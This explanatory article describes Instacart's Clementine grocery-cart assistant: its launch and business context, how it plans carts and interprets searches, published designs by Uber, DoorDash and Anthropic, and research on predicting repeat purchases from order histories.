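# Clementine, Instacart's AI assistant for building grocery carts

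## What Instacart launched and how its service works

Clementine is an AI assistant for buying groceries. Instacart, a grocery delivery company in San Francisco, released it on 9 September 2026 to most of its customers in the United States and Canada. The customer types a request, supplies a recipe or photographs a shopping list, and Clementine proposes products from one chosen store. The customer can then change the selection and pay. Walmart, Kroger and Amazon already had their own assistants, according to Modern Retail's *Instacart launches custom AI assistants for retailers, and its own* (2026). Seven weeks after the launch, the delivery company DoorDash offered to buy Instacart for $17 billion, Fortune reported.

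### The grocery service underneath

To order on Instacart, a customer picks a retailer in the app or on the website, fills a cart from that retailer's catalog and chooses delivery or pickup. For a delivery, a worker called a shopper usually collects the items in the store, pays for them and takes them to the customer's door. If an item is out of stock, the shopper looks for a replacement. About 600,000 shoppers completed at least one order in December 2025, according to Instacart's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for that year. They set their own schedules, and the average shopper works fewer than ten hours a week.

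The retailer owns the shelves, so Instacart has to work out remotely what is on them. This causes much of the difficulty in building a cart automatically.

Instacart told its shareholders in February 2026 that more than 26 million customers had used its service in 2025, about 10 million of whom ordered in December. The company handled 338.8 million orders that year, worth $37.2 billion including taxes, tips and fees, or about $110 per order on average. By the middle of 2026, the average had risen to $115.

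Instacart's own revenue in 2025 was $3.7 billion, most of it from fees. Customers pay service and delivery fees, or a membership called Instacart+ that removes the delivery fee on orders above a certain size, and retailers pay for the customers Instacart brings them. A little over $1 billion came from "advertising and other", which covers brands paying for clicks, views and redeemed coupons, along with software Instacart sells to its partners. The company therefore has a financial interest in how much customers buy and whose products they choose. In December 2026, Instacart began testing ads inside Clementine, according to PYMNTS's *Instacart Tests Ads in AI Shopping Assistant Clementine* (2026).

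In principle, retailers set their own prices on Instacart. A chain can charge the same there as in its stores, and Instacart wrote to its shareholders that two regional grocers, Hy-Vee and Raley's, had recently switched to doing so across all their stores. However, House Oversight Democrats questioned "what role Instacart plays in setting prices" in a letter to its chief executive, Chris Rogers.

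### The launch and the six uses

Clementine is available in Instacart's own app and website, which the company calls its Marketplace. To open it, the customer first selects a retailer, because every suggestion has to come from that store's catalog. On a phone, the Clementine icon then appears at the top right, above the search bar; on a computer, it is at the top of the left-hand navigation bar.

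Instacart's launch release, *Meet Clementine* (2026), describes six uses, two of which start from past orders or an existing list. When a customer asks to "shop my usuals" or "restock my pantry staples", Clementine assembles a list from past orders. A customer can also photograph a paper list or take a screenshot of a digital one, and Clementine converts the picture into products from the store.

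Recipes and occasions require more work from the software because the customer describes a result without listing the products. When a customer asks for dinner ideas, Clementine writes recipes on the spot or takes them from publishers, and the ingredients become the shopping list. For occasions, Instacart gives the example of "everything for a football watch party for 20 people". Clementine has to choose food that suits the party and estimate how much 20 people will eat before it can search the store.

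The remaining two uses, household preferences and deals, are more like conditions on the others. Customers can record once that they eat gluten-free, vegetarian, nut-free or organic food, and Clementine is supposed to apply this everywhere. It can also point out promotions and cheaper alternatives. In June, John Adams, Instacart's head of product, announced an earlier stage of the assistant in *From idea to your cart in seconds*. He gave the example of getting everything for a backyard barbecue for ten people for under $100, which combines an occasion with a budget.

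Instacart is inconsistent about whether Clementine produces a cart or a list. In its release, the company promises "a personalized, ready-to-buy cart in seconds", but when it describes reordering, occasions and photographed lists, it says Clementine makes a list, which the customer then adds to the cart. Engadget's *Instacart now has its own AI assistant called Clementine* describes the same two steps. The second step takes little effort, but it matters because it gives the customer a chance to remove items. According to Adams, the assistant completes nothing without an explicit action by the customer, who reviews everything before checkout.

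*Instacart rolls out AI tools for grocers* (Newsio, 4 November 2025) reported a set of AI products for retailers, including Instacart Cart Assistant, a version of the assistant that grocers put on their own websites and apps. In February 2026 Instacart told shareholders that it had begun developing a similar tool for its own Marketplace, which it was testing with customers from early that year. By June it had opened the assistant to "millions" of customers in the United States, who could reach it through a green diamond in the search bar. The tool still had no settled name. Adams called it "our AI assistant", while the help pages called it Cart Assistant, the same name as the product for grocers. Instacart introduced the name Clementine in September, when it also brought the assistant to Canada.

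### The figures behind the product

Instacart argues that Clementine draws on better data than the shopping-list tools any company could build with a good AI model. In its release, the company says it has handled over 1.6 billion orders in its lifetime, lists over 2 billion items in its catalog, and receives over 10 million inventory signals a day from nearly 100,000 stores. These are Instacart's own counts as of 31 December 2025, eight months before the launch.

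The figure of 2 billion items makes sense if an item means a product in one particular store, so that the same milk in two stores counts twice. The number of different groceries is far smaller, and Adams spoke in June of "tens of millions of unique items". Spread over 100,000 stores, 2 billion comes to about 20,000 items per store, which is believable for a supermarket.

The 10 million daily inventory signals look thinner when divided the same way, at about 100 per store for those 20,000 items. Instacart does not define a signal in the release, and one might cover many items. If each covered only one, Instacart would receive a signal about the average item roughly once every 200 days, though surely more often for popular products and less often for obscure ones. Either way, the claim that Clementine works from what is on the shelves "in real time" must refer to an estimate for most items,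 rather than a fresh check of every shelf.

Instacart's annual reports show 902 million orders from 2023 to 2025, more than half of the lifetime total, so most of its order data reflects fairly recent shopping. But "My usuals" depends on a household's own orders, and a new customer has none.

Instacart cited a survey it commissioned as evidence that people want such a tool. The Harris Poll questioned 2,059 American adults online from 2 to 4 June 2026, with a stated precision of plus or minus 2.7 percentage points. In the survey, 83% said deciding what to make for dinner causes them stress, and nearly a third said deciding is harder than cooking. Only 8% were already using AI for meal planning or grocery shopping.

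Instacart has reported two figures for the poll question most relevant to Clementine, whether people would be interested in an AI assistant that could help. Adams wrote "more than two in three" in June. The September release has "more than three in five" and cites the same poll in a footnote. Both can be true, since any share above two thirds is also above three fifths, but companies don't usually understate favorable results, and the release doesn't explain the change. Perhaps Instacart grouped the answers differently the second time.

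Neither number is strong evidence, because respondents can say yes to a helpful assistant without committing to anything, and the survey sampled American adults in general rather than Instacart's customers. The research firm Gartner, whose analyst Greg Carlucci spoke to Modern Retail at the launch, reports more caution among consumers. It says 44% of American consumers are willing to let AI help with some kinds of shopping task but are not yet comfortable with AI that both builds the cart and completes the purchase. Instacart's design is consistent with this finding, since it leaves the last step to the customer.

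### From a sentence to a cart

The part of such a system that copes with a sentence like "high-protein easy dinners for two" is a large language model, an AI model trained on large amounts of text that can interpret and write ordinary language. A conventional search engine does poorly with the request because it matches words against product names and categories, and no store sells a product called "easy dinner". Instacart's engineers describe this trouble in Instacart's *Building The Intent Engine*, an account of how they brought language models into the company's ordinary search bar. Queries such as "healthy food" and "frozen snacks", they write, are common but hard to act on. (The account concerns search, and it would be wrong to read it as a description of Clementine.)

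A language model has learned from enough recipes and menus to propose meals, such as a chicken stir-fry and a lentil soup, and list their ingredients. It turns each ingredient into a planned item, which is an entry such as "soy sauce, one bottle" for which no one has chosen a product yet. The model cannot learn from its training whether the local store has soy sauce this afternoon, what it costs there, or which brand the household bought last time. Those facts have to come from the store's catalog, the customer's order history and some estimate of stock.

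Producing a cart, rather than just better search results, shifts the searching and choosing from the customer to the software. Uber's engineers describe the difference in their account of Uber Cart Assistant, a rival product with a confusingly similar name inside the Uber Eats app. In the older way of shopping, they explain, the customer breaks an intention into separate searches, picks a product from each set of results and then checks out. With an assistant, the customer states the intention once, reviews a draft cart and checks out.

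An assistant that builds a cart has to make choices that a search leaves to the customer. A search for pasta can return forty products in a mediocre order and still be useful, because the customer can pick the right one. A cart has to contain one particular pasta, in one size and quantity, and it has to be in stock. The products also have to suit each other. Sauce for four with pasta for two is a mistake, even if each choice looks fine alone. Small error rates also add up. If an assistant picks the right product 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a cart of twenty products will be entirely right only about 36% of the time. At 99% per product, the figure is 82%. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of Clementine, but they show why it matters that customers review the cart before checkout.

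### What Instacart has disclosed about the technology

Adams wrote in June that Clementine relies on Instacart's own machine-learning models for search, recommendations and availability. It draws on the customer's order history, information from each conversation, and Smart Shop, an older Instacart feature that tracks a household's tastes and dietary preferences. Instacart uses what customers accept, change and reject to develop later versions. The company has confirmed that the grocers' version runs on the same underlying technology.

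In help text published before the name change, Instacart also says that the assistant "uses generative AI", meaning models that produce new text or images, to power parts of the experience. The help text is much more cautious than the press release. In it, Instacart warns that answers may be wrong or out of date, prices in recommendations may be estimates, and suggested items may be unavailable. It also advises customers with allergies to read the packaging.

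Instacart has not said which language model or models Clementine uses, or whether it built them itself or pays another company for them. One strong hint is that OpenAI (2025) announced in December 2025 that Instacart uses its models through a programming interface "to complement its proprietary technologies", for personalized recommendations among other things. But OpenAI did not specify which Instacart features use its models, and the announcement came nine months before Clementine had a name. Instacart's partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't show which model Clementine uses either, because they cover carts that a customer starts in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini and finishes on Instacart. Ryan Hamburger, Instacart's chief commercial officer, told Modern Retail that OpenAI does not get the same level of data as the assistant on Instacart's own platform, and that Instacart wants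 to keep that data as a competitive advantage.

Instacart also has not explained how Clementine divides work between a language model and the older search and inventory systems, how it reads a photographed list, or how often it chooses the wrong product. Instacart has published engineering accounts of some of those older systems, but it is unclear whether Clementine uses them in the same form. The closest published account of how a complete assistant of this kind works is Uber's description of its own.

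## Turning a message or photo into a list of items

A parent might ask Clementine for "five days of lunches for two kids, no nuts, under $40". Delivery companies advertise similar requests. Retail Insight Network listed "budget-conscious lunches" among the things customers can ask Clementine for, and *Building DoorDash Assistant* (Wei, Zhan and colleagues at DoorDash, 2026) gives the example of a week's vegetarian groceries for two people on a $60 budget.

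The parent's message doesn't name a single product. Two children over five days need ten lunches. One sensible menu is a turkey and cheese sandwich, an apple, a yogurt and some crackers, which makes six planned items:

| Planned item | Search words | Context | Quantity | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | nut-free sandwich bread | Ten sandwiches for children | 20 slices | No nuts |
| Sliced turkey | sliced turkey | Sandwich filling | About 1 pound | No nuts |
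| Cheese | cheese slices | Sandwich filling, with the turkey | 10 slices | No nuts |
| Apples | apples | One per lunch, eaten whole | 10 | No nuts |
| Yogurt | yogurt cups | Single servings for a lunchbox | 10 cups | No nuts, toppings included |
| Crackers | nut-free crackers | Side for a lunchbox | 10 small servings | No nuts |

The $40 limit doesn't belong in any row because it applies to the whole cart.

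Much of this table is guesswork. The parent never mentioned sandwiches, and wraps or cold pasta would have met the request just as well. Even "no nuts" could mean either a school rule against nut ingredients or an allergy serious enough that a warning about traces on the packet matters. An assistant can settle some of these points by checking the household's past orders or by asking. Otherwise, it builds the cart on assumptions that the parent first sees when reviewing it.

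### The planning step in Uber's design

*Cart Assistant* (Biyani, Sahoo and Sousa, 2026) explains how Uber's software draws up such a list. Uber had released a trial version of the software, called Uber Cart Assistant, earlier that year. The engineers call its design a state graph, a workflow of separate steps with fixed routes between them.

A language model first reads the request and writes the plan. Ordinary search software then looks up candidate products for each planned item in the chosen store, along with their prices, availability and promotions. Another model call picks out the candidates that suit the purpose. Program code applies the price limits, and a model and code together convert household amounts into packages the store sells. Finally, code assembles the cart, and a model writes any accompanying recipe or explanation. Checks run at several points. Uber's rule is to use language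 models where the wording is ambiguous and conventional code for tasks such as handling prices, eligibility and arithmetic.

The planning model returns structured output, which means it fills in named fields instead of writing a paragraph. The next program can read the quantity directly from the quantity field, and the system can reject a plan with a missing or malformed field before searching for anything. This check covers only the plan's format, so it would accept "peanut butter crackers" in the search field even if that were the wrong item.

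One message can mix several kinds of request. Biyani and colleagues describe a customer who wants to cook pasta for two and also needs paper towels and a vegan protein powder for under $20. The planner has to work out the ingredients for the pasta, add the paper towels to the list unchanged, and apply the price limit only to the powder.

The planner also separates the search words from the reason the customer needs the product. For a gluten-free lasagna, one planned item has the search words "gluten-free pasta", and a separate context field records that the pasta is for lasagna and must be gluten-free. The search engine gets the short query, and the model that later compares products gets the context. Putting everything into the query could make the results worse, since a search engine that matches words may well return products containing nuts when the query includes "no nuts".

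The planner distinguishes a price limit on one item from a limit on the whole cart. If a customer asks for "milk under $5", the limit applies to the milk. If the customer wants eggs, bread and milk for under $30 in total, the planner records a limit on the cart, and later steps enforce it with the store's actual prices. In the lunch example, if the planner had attached the $40 limit to each item, the total could have exceeded $40, because a single item such as a box of crackers rarely costs that much. The planner also turns requests such as "cheapest bacon" or "snacks on sale" into fields that the search and ranking software can use.

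The plan records whether the customer stated each quantity or the software estimated it. The parent stated none, so all six quantities in the table are estimates. A later step can round these to package sizes more freely than it could round a stated quantity such as "12 eggs".

Uber's planning step accepts either text or a photo and produces the same fields from both, so the later steps can work the same way. A photographed shopping list is easier than the lunch request in one respect, because the customer has already decided what to buy. But a list rarely explains what each item is for, so the context field is left nearly empty. Photos also introduce misreadings. If the model reads a scribbled "leeks" as "beets", the result is still a valid planned item, so no check on the plan's form will catch the error. Biyani and colleagues give no error rate for photos. According to Instacart's product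 description, Cart Assistant customers can photograph a recipe or a handwritten list, but the description includes no accuracy figures either.

### How Instacart interprets a search

Once Clementine has a plan, it has to find products that match the plan's search words. "Apples" and "cheese slices" are ordinary queries, like those customers have typed into Instacart's search bar for years. In November 2025, Instacart's engineers described how they had rebuilt the Intent Engine, the software that interprets these queries. Instacart hasn't confirmed that Clementine uses it, but it seems unlikely that the company would build a second one.

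The older software used separate models for different jobs, and the engineers trained several of them on what customers did after searching. This data is noisy, since someone may search for bread and then buy bananas. It is also scarce for unusual queries, such as "2% reduced-fat ultra-pasteurized chocolate milk". One model could also undo another's correct result. Gudla and Tenneti (2025) gave an example in their engineering conference talk, *How Instacart transformed its search and discovery using an LLM-driven approach*. For the query "humm", the name of a kombucha brand, one model identified the brand correctly, and then the spelling corrector changed the word to "hummus".

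The Intent Engine uses language models for three tasks: classifying a query by product category, rewriting it, and tagging its parts.

**Classification** assigns the query to places in Instacart's catalog tree, which has about 10,000 category labels, some 6,000 of them in common use. At first the team gave a language model the queries and the tree and asked for the best matches. The answers looked sensible, but they did poorly in a live test with customers. For "protein", the model chose foods such as chicken and tofu, while people who type that word into Instacart mostly want protein shakes and bars. The team then changed the procedure to three steps:

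1. The software retrieves the categories from which customers most often bought something after typing the query.
2. A language model ranks those candidates, with further information from Instacart in its instructions.
3. A filter converts the query and each chosen category into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and discards any category whose numbers are too far from the query's.

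Gudla and Tenneti reported that, for rare queries, precision rose by more than 18 percentage points and recall by more than 70. Precision is the share of the system's answers that are right, and recall is the share of the right answers that it finds. The old models had therefore found fewer than 30% of the correct categories for these queries.

**Rewriting** the query helps when a search for the customer's exact words finds few or no products at a store. The old system took alternative queries from records of customers' sessions and covered only 50% of search traffic. When the engineers just asked a language model for rewrites, it turned "1% milk" into "one percent milk", which is correct but doesn't help. They then wrote separate instructions for substitutes, broader queries and synonyms, with worked examples in each. For avocado oil, the model gave olive oil as a substitute, "healthy cooking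 oil" as a broader query and "avocado extract" as a synonym, though that is arguably not the same thing. Coverage rose to over 95%, with a precision of at least 90% for all three types. According to Gudla and Tenneti, far fewer searches now return no results.

Rewriting a query can remove its most important part. If a small store has no match for "nut-free crackers", the natural broader query is "crackers", which will return many products, including some with nuts. An assistant that picks products for the customer therefore needs a record of the restriction outside the search words, and Uber's context field provides one.

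**Tagging**, which engineers call semantic role labeling, marks the parts of a query that name a product, a brand or an attribute. In "organic gluten-free crackers", "crackers" is the product, and "organic" and "gluten-free" are attributes. Instacart's search, filters and advertising use these tags.

The engineers wanted a large language model to write the tags, but running it for every search would have been too slow and expensive. Because customers often type the same short queries, the model tags the common ones in advance, with help from Instacart's records. For example, those records show that customers who type "verdant machine" (a fictitious brand Instacart uses as an illustration) go on to buy smoothies, so the model doesn't mistake the query for machinery. The software checks the tags against the catalog and stores them in a cache, a table of ready answers that it can look up almost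 instantly.

For queries that are not in the cache, Instacart runs a much smaller model, Llama-3-8B. The 8B stands for 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The engineers trained it on the large model's answers, using a technique called LoRA that adds a small set of new parameters instead of changing all the old ones. They compared the two models by F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number:

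F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. If a model tags "organic gluten-free crackers" as organic and crackers but misses gluten-free, its precision is 100%, its recall is 67% and its F1 is 80%.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 96.4% | 95.0% | 95.7% |
| Large model | 95.4% | 96.2% | 95.8% |

The two F1 scores are nearly equal, but the small model adds fewer wrong tags and misses more correct ones (5.0% against 3.8%). That tradeoff is fair for most searches, but bad when the missed tag is "nut-free". Instacart doesn't break the results down by type of tag, so we can't tell how often this happens.

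The small model at first took nearly 700 milliseconds per query. The engineers cut this to 300 by merging the added parameters into the main model and moving to faster chips. Storing the model's numbers less precisely would have cut the time by another 10%, but they decided against it because recall fell slightly. The cache now answers most queries, leaving about 2% for the live model. In a live test, customers with rare queries scrolled 6% less before finding a product, and complaints about poor results for such queries fell by half. Instacart doesn't give the number of complaints, so it's unclear how large that improvement was.

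A planner that breaks a long, unusual request, such as "five days of lunches for two kids, no nuts, under $40", into short, common searches, such as "apples", "yogurt cups" and "sliced turkey", lets a grocery company keep using search software that it has spent years tuning. The results for the short searches are also very probably cached, while those for the full request won't be. Before Clementine, Instacart tried something similar with Ask Instacart, a feature that translated questions into searches. It turned a question about healthy food for a baby into a search for fruit slices, which the normal search system then handled. According to the conference speakers, the main lesson was that the model needed a lot of information from Instacart to give decent results.

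### The brownie recipe problem

Anirban Kundu, Instacart's chief technology officer, described the same difficulty with the company's ordering systems in general at an event held by the technology publication VentureBeat. VentureBeat reported the talk in early February 2026 in *The ‘brownie recipe problem’*.

A language model can easily produce a recipe for brownies. To help someone buy the ingredients, the system also has to account for what is available nearby, whether this customer prefers organic eggs, and whether the food will survive delivery. Kundu distinguished a "world of reasoning" from a "world of state", which is the actual condition of stores and deliveries.

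Instacart divides the work between a large model and smaller ones to keep responses fast. The large model interprets the request and sorts products into categories, then passes the result to the smaller models. Some of these deal with how products relate to each other, such as what goes with what and what can replace a missing product. Others deal with meaning, such as which snacks are both healthy and likely to appeal to an eight-year-old. Kundu said that giving the large model everything, including the customer's full purchase history, would make its input unmanageably large and slow it down. Instacart would ideally like to respond in under a second, and Kundu thought customers would leave if they had to wait 15 seconds at every step.

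Kundu also said Instacart prefers many small "microagents" to one large agent. An agent here is a model that can take actions through other software, for example by searching a catalog. Instacart prefers small ones because it has to connect to retailers' tills, catalogs and payment systems, which update at different intervals and fail in different ways, and handling them all in a single program was "very unwieldy". Kundu estimated the team spent about two thirds of its time on errors in two of the standard protocols it uses for these connections.

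### A fixed chain or one model in a loop

Uber's engineers decided the order of the steps in advance. The main alternative is to let the model decide, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, recommends in *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents* (Shazal and Koen, 2026). In this design, one model receives the request and a set of tools, such as catalog search and the cart. It calls a tool, receives the result and chooses its next action, repeating this until the task is complete. When a task needs special instructions, the model loads a "skill", a written procedure such as one for planning a purchase or handling a return.

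For the lunches, the model might search for all six products at once. If the results contained no nut-free crackers, it could search for rice cakes instead. It could also stop and ask whether "no nuts" means an allergy. In Uber's chain, developers have to define every such detour in advance, and Biyani and colleagues don't describe a way for later steps to return to the planner. If the planner chose turkey and the turkey is too expensive, the published design has no obvious way to switch to egg sandwiches. The loop is also better suited to a customer who changes the request halfway through, because the same model has the whole conversation in its context.

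The chain is easier to control than a loop. Each model call has a narrow job and a fixed answer format, so when a cart contains the wrong crackers, an engineer can check whether the planner dropped the restriction, the search returned poor candidates or the judging step chose badly. With a loop, two identical requests may take different paths. Shazal and Koen advise companies to test the final cart and reply and mostly ignore the path, because tests of the path break too easily. In their design, as in Uber's, ordinary code enforces limits and restricts the cart to real products, and the customer places the order. They also want key facts such as allergies in the model's permanent instructions so that it doesn't have to look them up.

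Speed depends on how many steps have to wait for each other. Uber processes planned items in parallel. For illustration, if each item needed three one-second steps, the six lunch products would take 18 seconds in sequence but about three in parallel. Biyani and colleagues write that, in practice, the total time now depends mainly on the slowest planned item and on how many items the system can process at once. A loop can also run its searches in parallel, but each time the model has to consider the results and choose again, the customer waits for another full response. Shazal and Koen's remedies include loading likely information at the start and using a more capable model, which may be slower per word but need fewer rounds. They also recommend showing results as they form, because a typical shopping reply otherwise leaves the screen blank for five or more seconds, compared with the one second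 Kundu hoped for.

Shazal and Koen support their design with comparisons at several large companies. They report that a single agent with skills consistently gave better results than either one enormous set of instructions or a team of specialized subagents. Each handoff from the main agent to a subagent loses some information, and it can multiply the amount of text the models process and add seconds of waiting. But they publish no figures, and Anthropic earns money when companies build on its models. The comparisons also don't settle the choice between a loop and Uber's chain, since the guide reports no test against that kind of chain.

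*Build, Judge, Optimize* (Herrera, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) describes a DoorDash grocery assistant that began as a single agent. As it took on more work, records of its tool calls filled up its input, its different duties interfered with each other, and an early misunderstanding could pass unnoticed into later actions. DoorDash replaced it with an orchestrator, an agent that coordinates several sub-agents. This gave the engineers more control but also produced errors that surfaced only several exchanges later.

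Some of those errors were the handoff losses that Shazal and Koen warn about. In one case, the orchestrator failed to pass on the customer's preferences, even though it had them. In the lunch example, that could mean a sub-agent searching for crackers without knowing that nuts were forbidden. Herrera and colleagues tried improving the written instructions for each sub-agent separately, then for the whole team together. On 238 test conversations, the jointly improved version met 84.7% of an AI judge's criteria, against 77.1% for the separately improved one. Part of the gain came from passing on preferences better. Herrera and colleagues don't report scores for the original single agent, so their results show that handoffs cause errors and can be improved, but not that the team beats one agent. Newer models may also cope better with the long inputs that DoorDash's early version couldn't handle.

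Uber's chain also has handoffs, but each one goes through a form. If the planner writes "no nuts" into the context of all six planned items, every later step that reads the field has it, and if the planner leaves it out, an engineer can see the omission in one place. That is a strong argument for using the chain when a single request should end in a draft cart, but the loop looks better for a long conversation in which the user keeps changing their mind. A company could also combine them by having one model handle the conversation and call a fixed chain whenever it needs a cart, which fits Shazal and Koen's advice to reserve subagents for narrow, self-contained tasks.

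It is unclear which of these Clementine resembles. Kundu describes large and small models, and the product description of Instacart Cart Assistant mentions "specialized recipe models" and three levels of content moderation. Both suggest a division of labor, but neither explains whether the models run in a fixed order or whether one directs the others.

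## Using past orders and stated preferences

A request to "order my usuals" doesn't specify a meal or product, so Clementine has to build the shopping list from the household's past orders. Instacart reports that customers tend to start with simple tasks such as restocking and move on to recipes later, which would make such requests many people's first experience of Clementine.

Instacart hasn't explained how Clementine draws up the list. Researchers call the underlying task next-basket prediction, which means using a customer's past orders and the time between them to predict which products the next order will contain. For the usuals, the software only has to consider products the household has bought before.

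### Counting past orders

The simplest method ranks each product by the share of past orders that contain it:

share = orders containing the product / all past orders

Suppose a household has ordered once a week for 20 weeks. Milk was in 18 of those orders, eggs in 12, and laundry detergent in 4, including last week's.

| Product | Share of orders | Average gap between purchases | Last bought | Days overdue |
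|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | 18/20 = 90% | About 8 days | 7 days ago | −1 |
| Eggs | 12/20 = 60% | About 12 days | 14 days ago | 2 |
| Detergent | 4/20 = 20% | About 35 days | 7 days ago | −28 |

Ranking by share puts milk first, then eggs, then detergent, which summarizes the household's habits well. One-off purchases, such as birthday candles at 5%, stay near the bottom. The method needs no training and no data from other customers, and the reason for each suggestion is easy to understand.

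The share of past orders containing detergent is a poor guide to when this household needs more. The household buys a bottle about every five weeks and bought one last week, so it almost certainly doesn't need another yet. The share should rise as the bottle runs out, but it falls with every order that doesn't include detergent. It is 20% right after the purchase and 17% (4 in 24) four weeks later, when the bottle is nearly empty.

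The remedy is to compare the time since the last purchase with the household's usual gap between purchases, as shown in the last column. Milk and eggs are roughly due, while detergent isn't due for another four weeks. A good ranking needs both measures, because with this one alone, a cereal that the household tried twice and disliked would look more overdue every week.

Neither measure covers what the household buys elsewhere. If someone there buys detergent at a warehouse club, Instacart's records will show detergent as overdue. A request for "my usuals" is also ambiguous. Some people mean everything they buy regularly, which would include the detergent, while others mean only what has run out, which would not.

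### Language models against simple counting

Cao, Dombe and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ranking Accuracy*, tested whether language models do better than counting. The researchers, who work at Walmart, used a public Instacart dataset, another from the data company Dunnhumby, and a private one from a large grocery platform. For each product in a customer's history, they calculated 28 numbers, including how often the customer bought it, the usual gap between purchases, how overdue the next purchase was, and how often shoppers overall buy it again.

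They gave these numbers to two conventional ranking programs they had trained on what other customers later bought: XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, and a plain neural network. They also gave the numbers, as text, to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two general-purpose language models with no special training for the task. The table shows the percentage of each method's top five suggestions that were in the customer's next order.

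| Method | Instacart data | Dunnhumby data | Private data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of past orders | 34% | 22% | 38% |
| XGBoost | 40% | 22% | 42% |
| Neural network | 41% | 23% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 19% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% | 16% | 32% |

The neural network did best on all three datasets, with XGBoost close behind. GPT-4o beat simple counting on the Instacart data, by about one extra correct product for every six customers, but lost to it on the other two. Gemini lost on all three. (The Dunnhumby percentages are low partly because customers often bought fewer than five of their old products again. Counting found 74% of the products they did buy.)

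The language models scored one product at a time, without seeing the alternatives. Cao and colleagues suggest that this made it hard to give milk and detergent scores that could be compared. They also reworded GPT-4o's instructions and added percentiles, which show whether a number is high or low compared with the customer's other products, but the rankings did not improve overall.

The study covers only 100 customers per dataset, so small differences mean little, and newer models may do better than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Still, the simplest method was hard to beat, even for language models that were given all the relevant numbers.

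Cao and colleagues also examined the models' stated reasons. They had each model name the three numbers that mattered most to its score for each product. They then replaced those numbers with typical values and had the trained programs rank the products again. If the ranking got much worse, the model had picked numbers that help predict purchases.

On the private data, hiding three random numbers from XGBoost lowered its top-five accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. Hiding GPT-4o's choices lowered it by 4.1 points and hiding Gemini's by 6.7. Hiding the three that a standard analysis of XGBoost had identified as most important lowered it by 8.4. On the Instacart data, GPT-4o's choices had as much effect on XGBoost as those from the standard analysis, but on the Dunnhumby data they had no more effect than random ones. So the stated reasons match what drives a good ranking only some of the time.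 The test also can't show whether those reasons produced the language model's own score.

On the Instacart data, the figures in the explanations matched the customer's record 99.6% of the time. But an accurate explanation can still be a poor reason to buy something. For example, "You bought detergent in 4 of your last 20 orders" doesn't explain why the customer should buy detergent this week.

Cao and colleagues recommend using a trained ranking program to choose the products and a language model only to write the explanation. Clementine may well work this way, since it relies partly on Instacart's own recommendation models, but the company hasn't confirmed this.

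### Training a language model on buying cycles

A language model can do better if it is trained for the task. *GrocLM* (Zhong, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model, which researchers at Penn State and Instacart developed together. The model predicts categories instead of specific products, because a household may switch between Gala and Fuji apples while its demand for apples stays the same.

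The team started from Llama-3-8B, the same small model that Instacart uses to tag search queries, and trained it in two stages:

1. The model learned the typical gap between purchases for each category and how much it varies. The researchers calculated each customer's average gap and then averaged those across customers. If three customers buy detergent every 28, 35 and 42 days, for example, the model learns 35. The team's own example for bananas is 7.3 days, with a standard deviation of 1.0.
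2. The model learned from individual customers' histories and current searches which categories they went on to buy.

The software also restricts the model to a fixed list of category names, because the next program could not use a slightly different name, such as "snack" instead of "snacks".

Zhong and colleagues tested the model on data from 80,659 customers and 4,904 categories. Of its top five categories, 14% were right, compared with 10% for the best of the 14 other methods. These figures aren't comparable with those of Cao and colleagues, because the model had to choose from thousands of categories. Leaving out the first stage of training lowered the share of correct categories by about half a percentage point, while leaving out the second lowered it by three. The typical gap between detergent purchases across all customers helps a little, but a household's own history helps much more.

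The researchers also tried putting the typical gaps into the model's instructions instead of training on them, but only 1% of the top five were then right. The untrained model scored 7% to 8% without any information about gaps, so something else about the longer instructions probably hurt it, which makes the 1% result weaker evidence for training.

The most relevant result comes from a live test of restocking on a large grocery platform, unnamed in the paper but presumably Instacart. The model had to predict which of a customer's past categories they would buy from in the following week. Customers added 7.5% more products to their carts per suggestion shown than with the existing system. Without the restriction on category names, the model did 5.1% worse than the existing system because it repeated categories or made them up.

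Simple counting isn't among the 14 methods, and Zhong and colleagues don't describe the old system. The results show that training on purchase histories improved Instacart's suggestions, but we can't tell how much of the gain a well-designed count of past orders would have achieved.

### The public dataset from 2017

Both studies use data that Instacart released in 2017 for a contest on Kaggle, a data-science competition website. The copy that Zhong and colleagues used has 206,209 customers, 49,688 products in 134 aisles, and about 3.2 million orders with 32.4 million product entries, or roughly 16 orders per customer and 10 products per order. In a second experiment, they used this data to test how well the model could predict the aisles of half the products in a basket when given the other half.

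The dataset is useful for studying habits because it gives the sequence of each customer's orders and the number of days between them. But it caps the gap between two orders at 30 days, so a household that orders every two months looks the same as one that orders monthly. It also has no prices, quantities, stores or stock levels. If eggs are missing from an order, researchers can't tell whether the customer had plenty at home or the store had run out.

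The data is also nine years old, and its 3.2 million orders are less than 1% of the number Instacart handled in 2025. It contains no conversations or dietary settings, so it can't show how an assistant should weigh a customer's instructions against their habits.

### What customers can state directly

Customers record their dietary choices in a preference center that Instacart expanded when it launched Clementine. According to Engadget, these settings can limit which recipes Clementine suggests.

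The center seems to have grown out of Smart Shop, the older system that Clementine also draws on. Danker, then Instacart's chief product officer, wrote in *Introducing Smart Shop* that more than 70% of the company's customers have at least one dietary preference. According to Danker, customers could choose from 14 common preferences in their settings, including vegan, lactose-free and low-sodium, or Smart Shop could infer preferences from their purchases and frequent searches.

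A shopper's diet is hard to infer from past orders because many purchases fit several diets. Chicken breast is low in carbohydrates, but many people who buy it aren't avoiding them. Instacart used language models to look for patterns that suggest a deliberate choice, and the app then asked shoppers questions such as "Show more low-carb options?" to check the guess. Asking is sensible because an uncorrected wrong guess could affect every later suggestion.

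Instacart created 30 Health Tags, such as "high protein" and "low sugar", so that its software can tell which products satisfy a customer's preferences. AI models assign the tags from product data and photographs, and people review the results. At the time of Danker's post, the tags covered about half a million food and drink products, out of a catalog of 17 million unique products that also included non-food goods. The tagged products are probably among the more popular, but a customer who sets a preference can't assume that the tags cover everything in the store.

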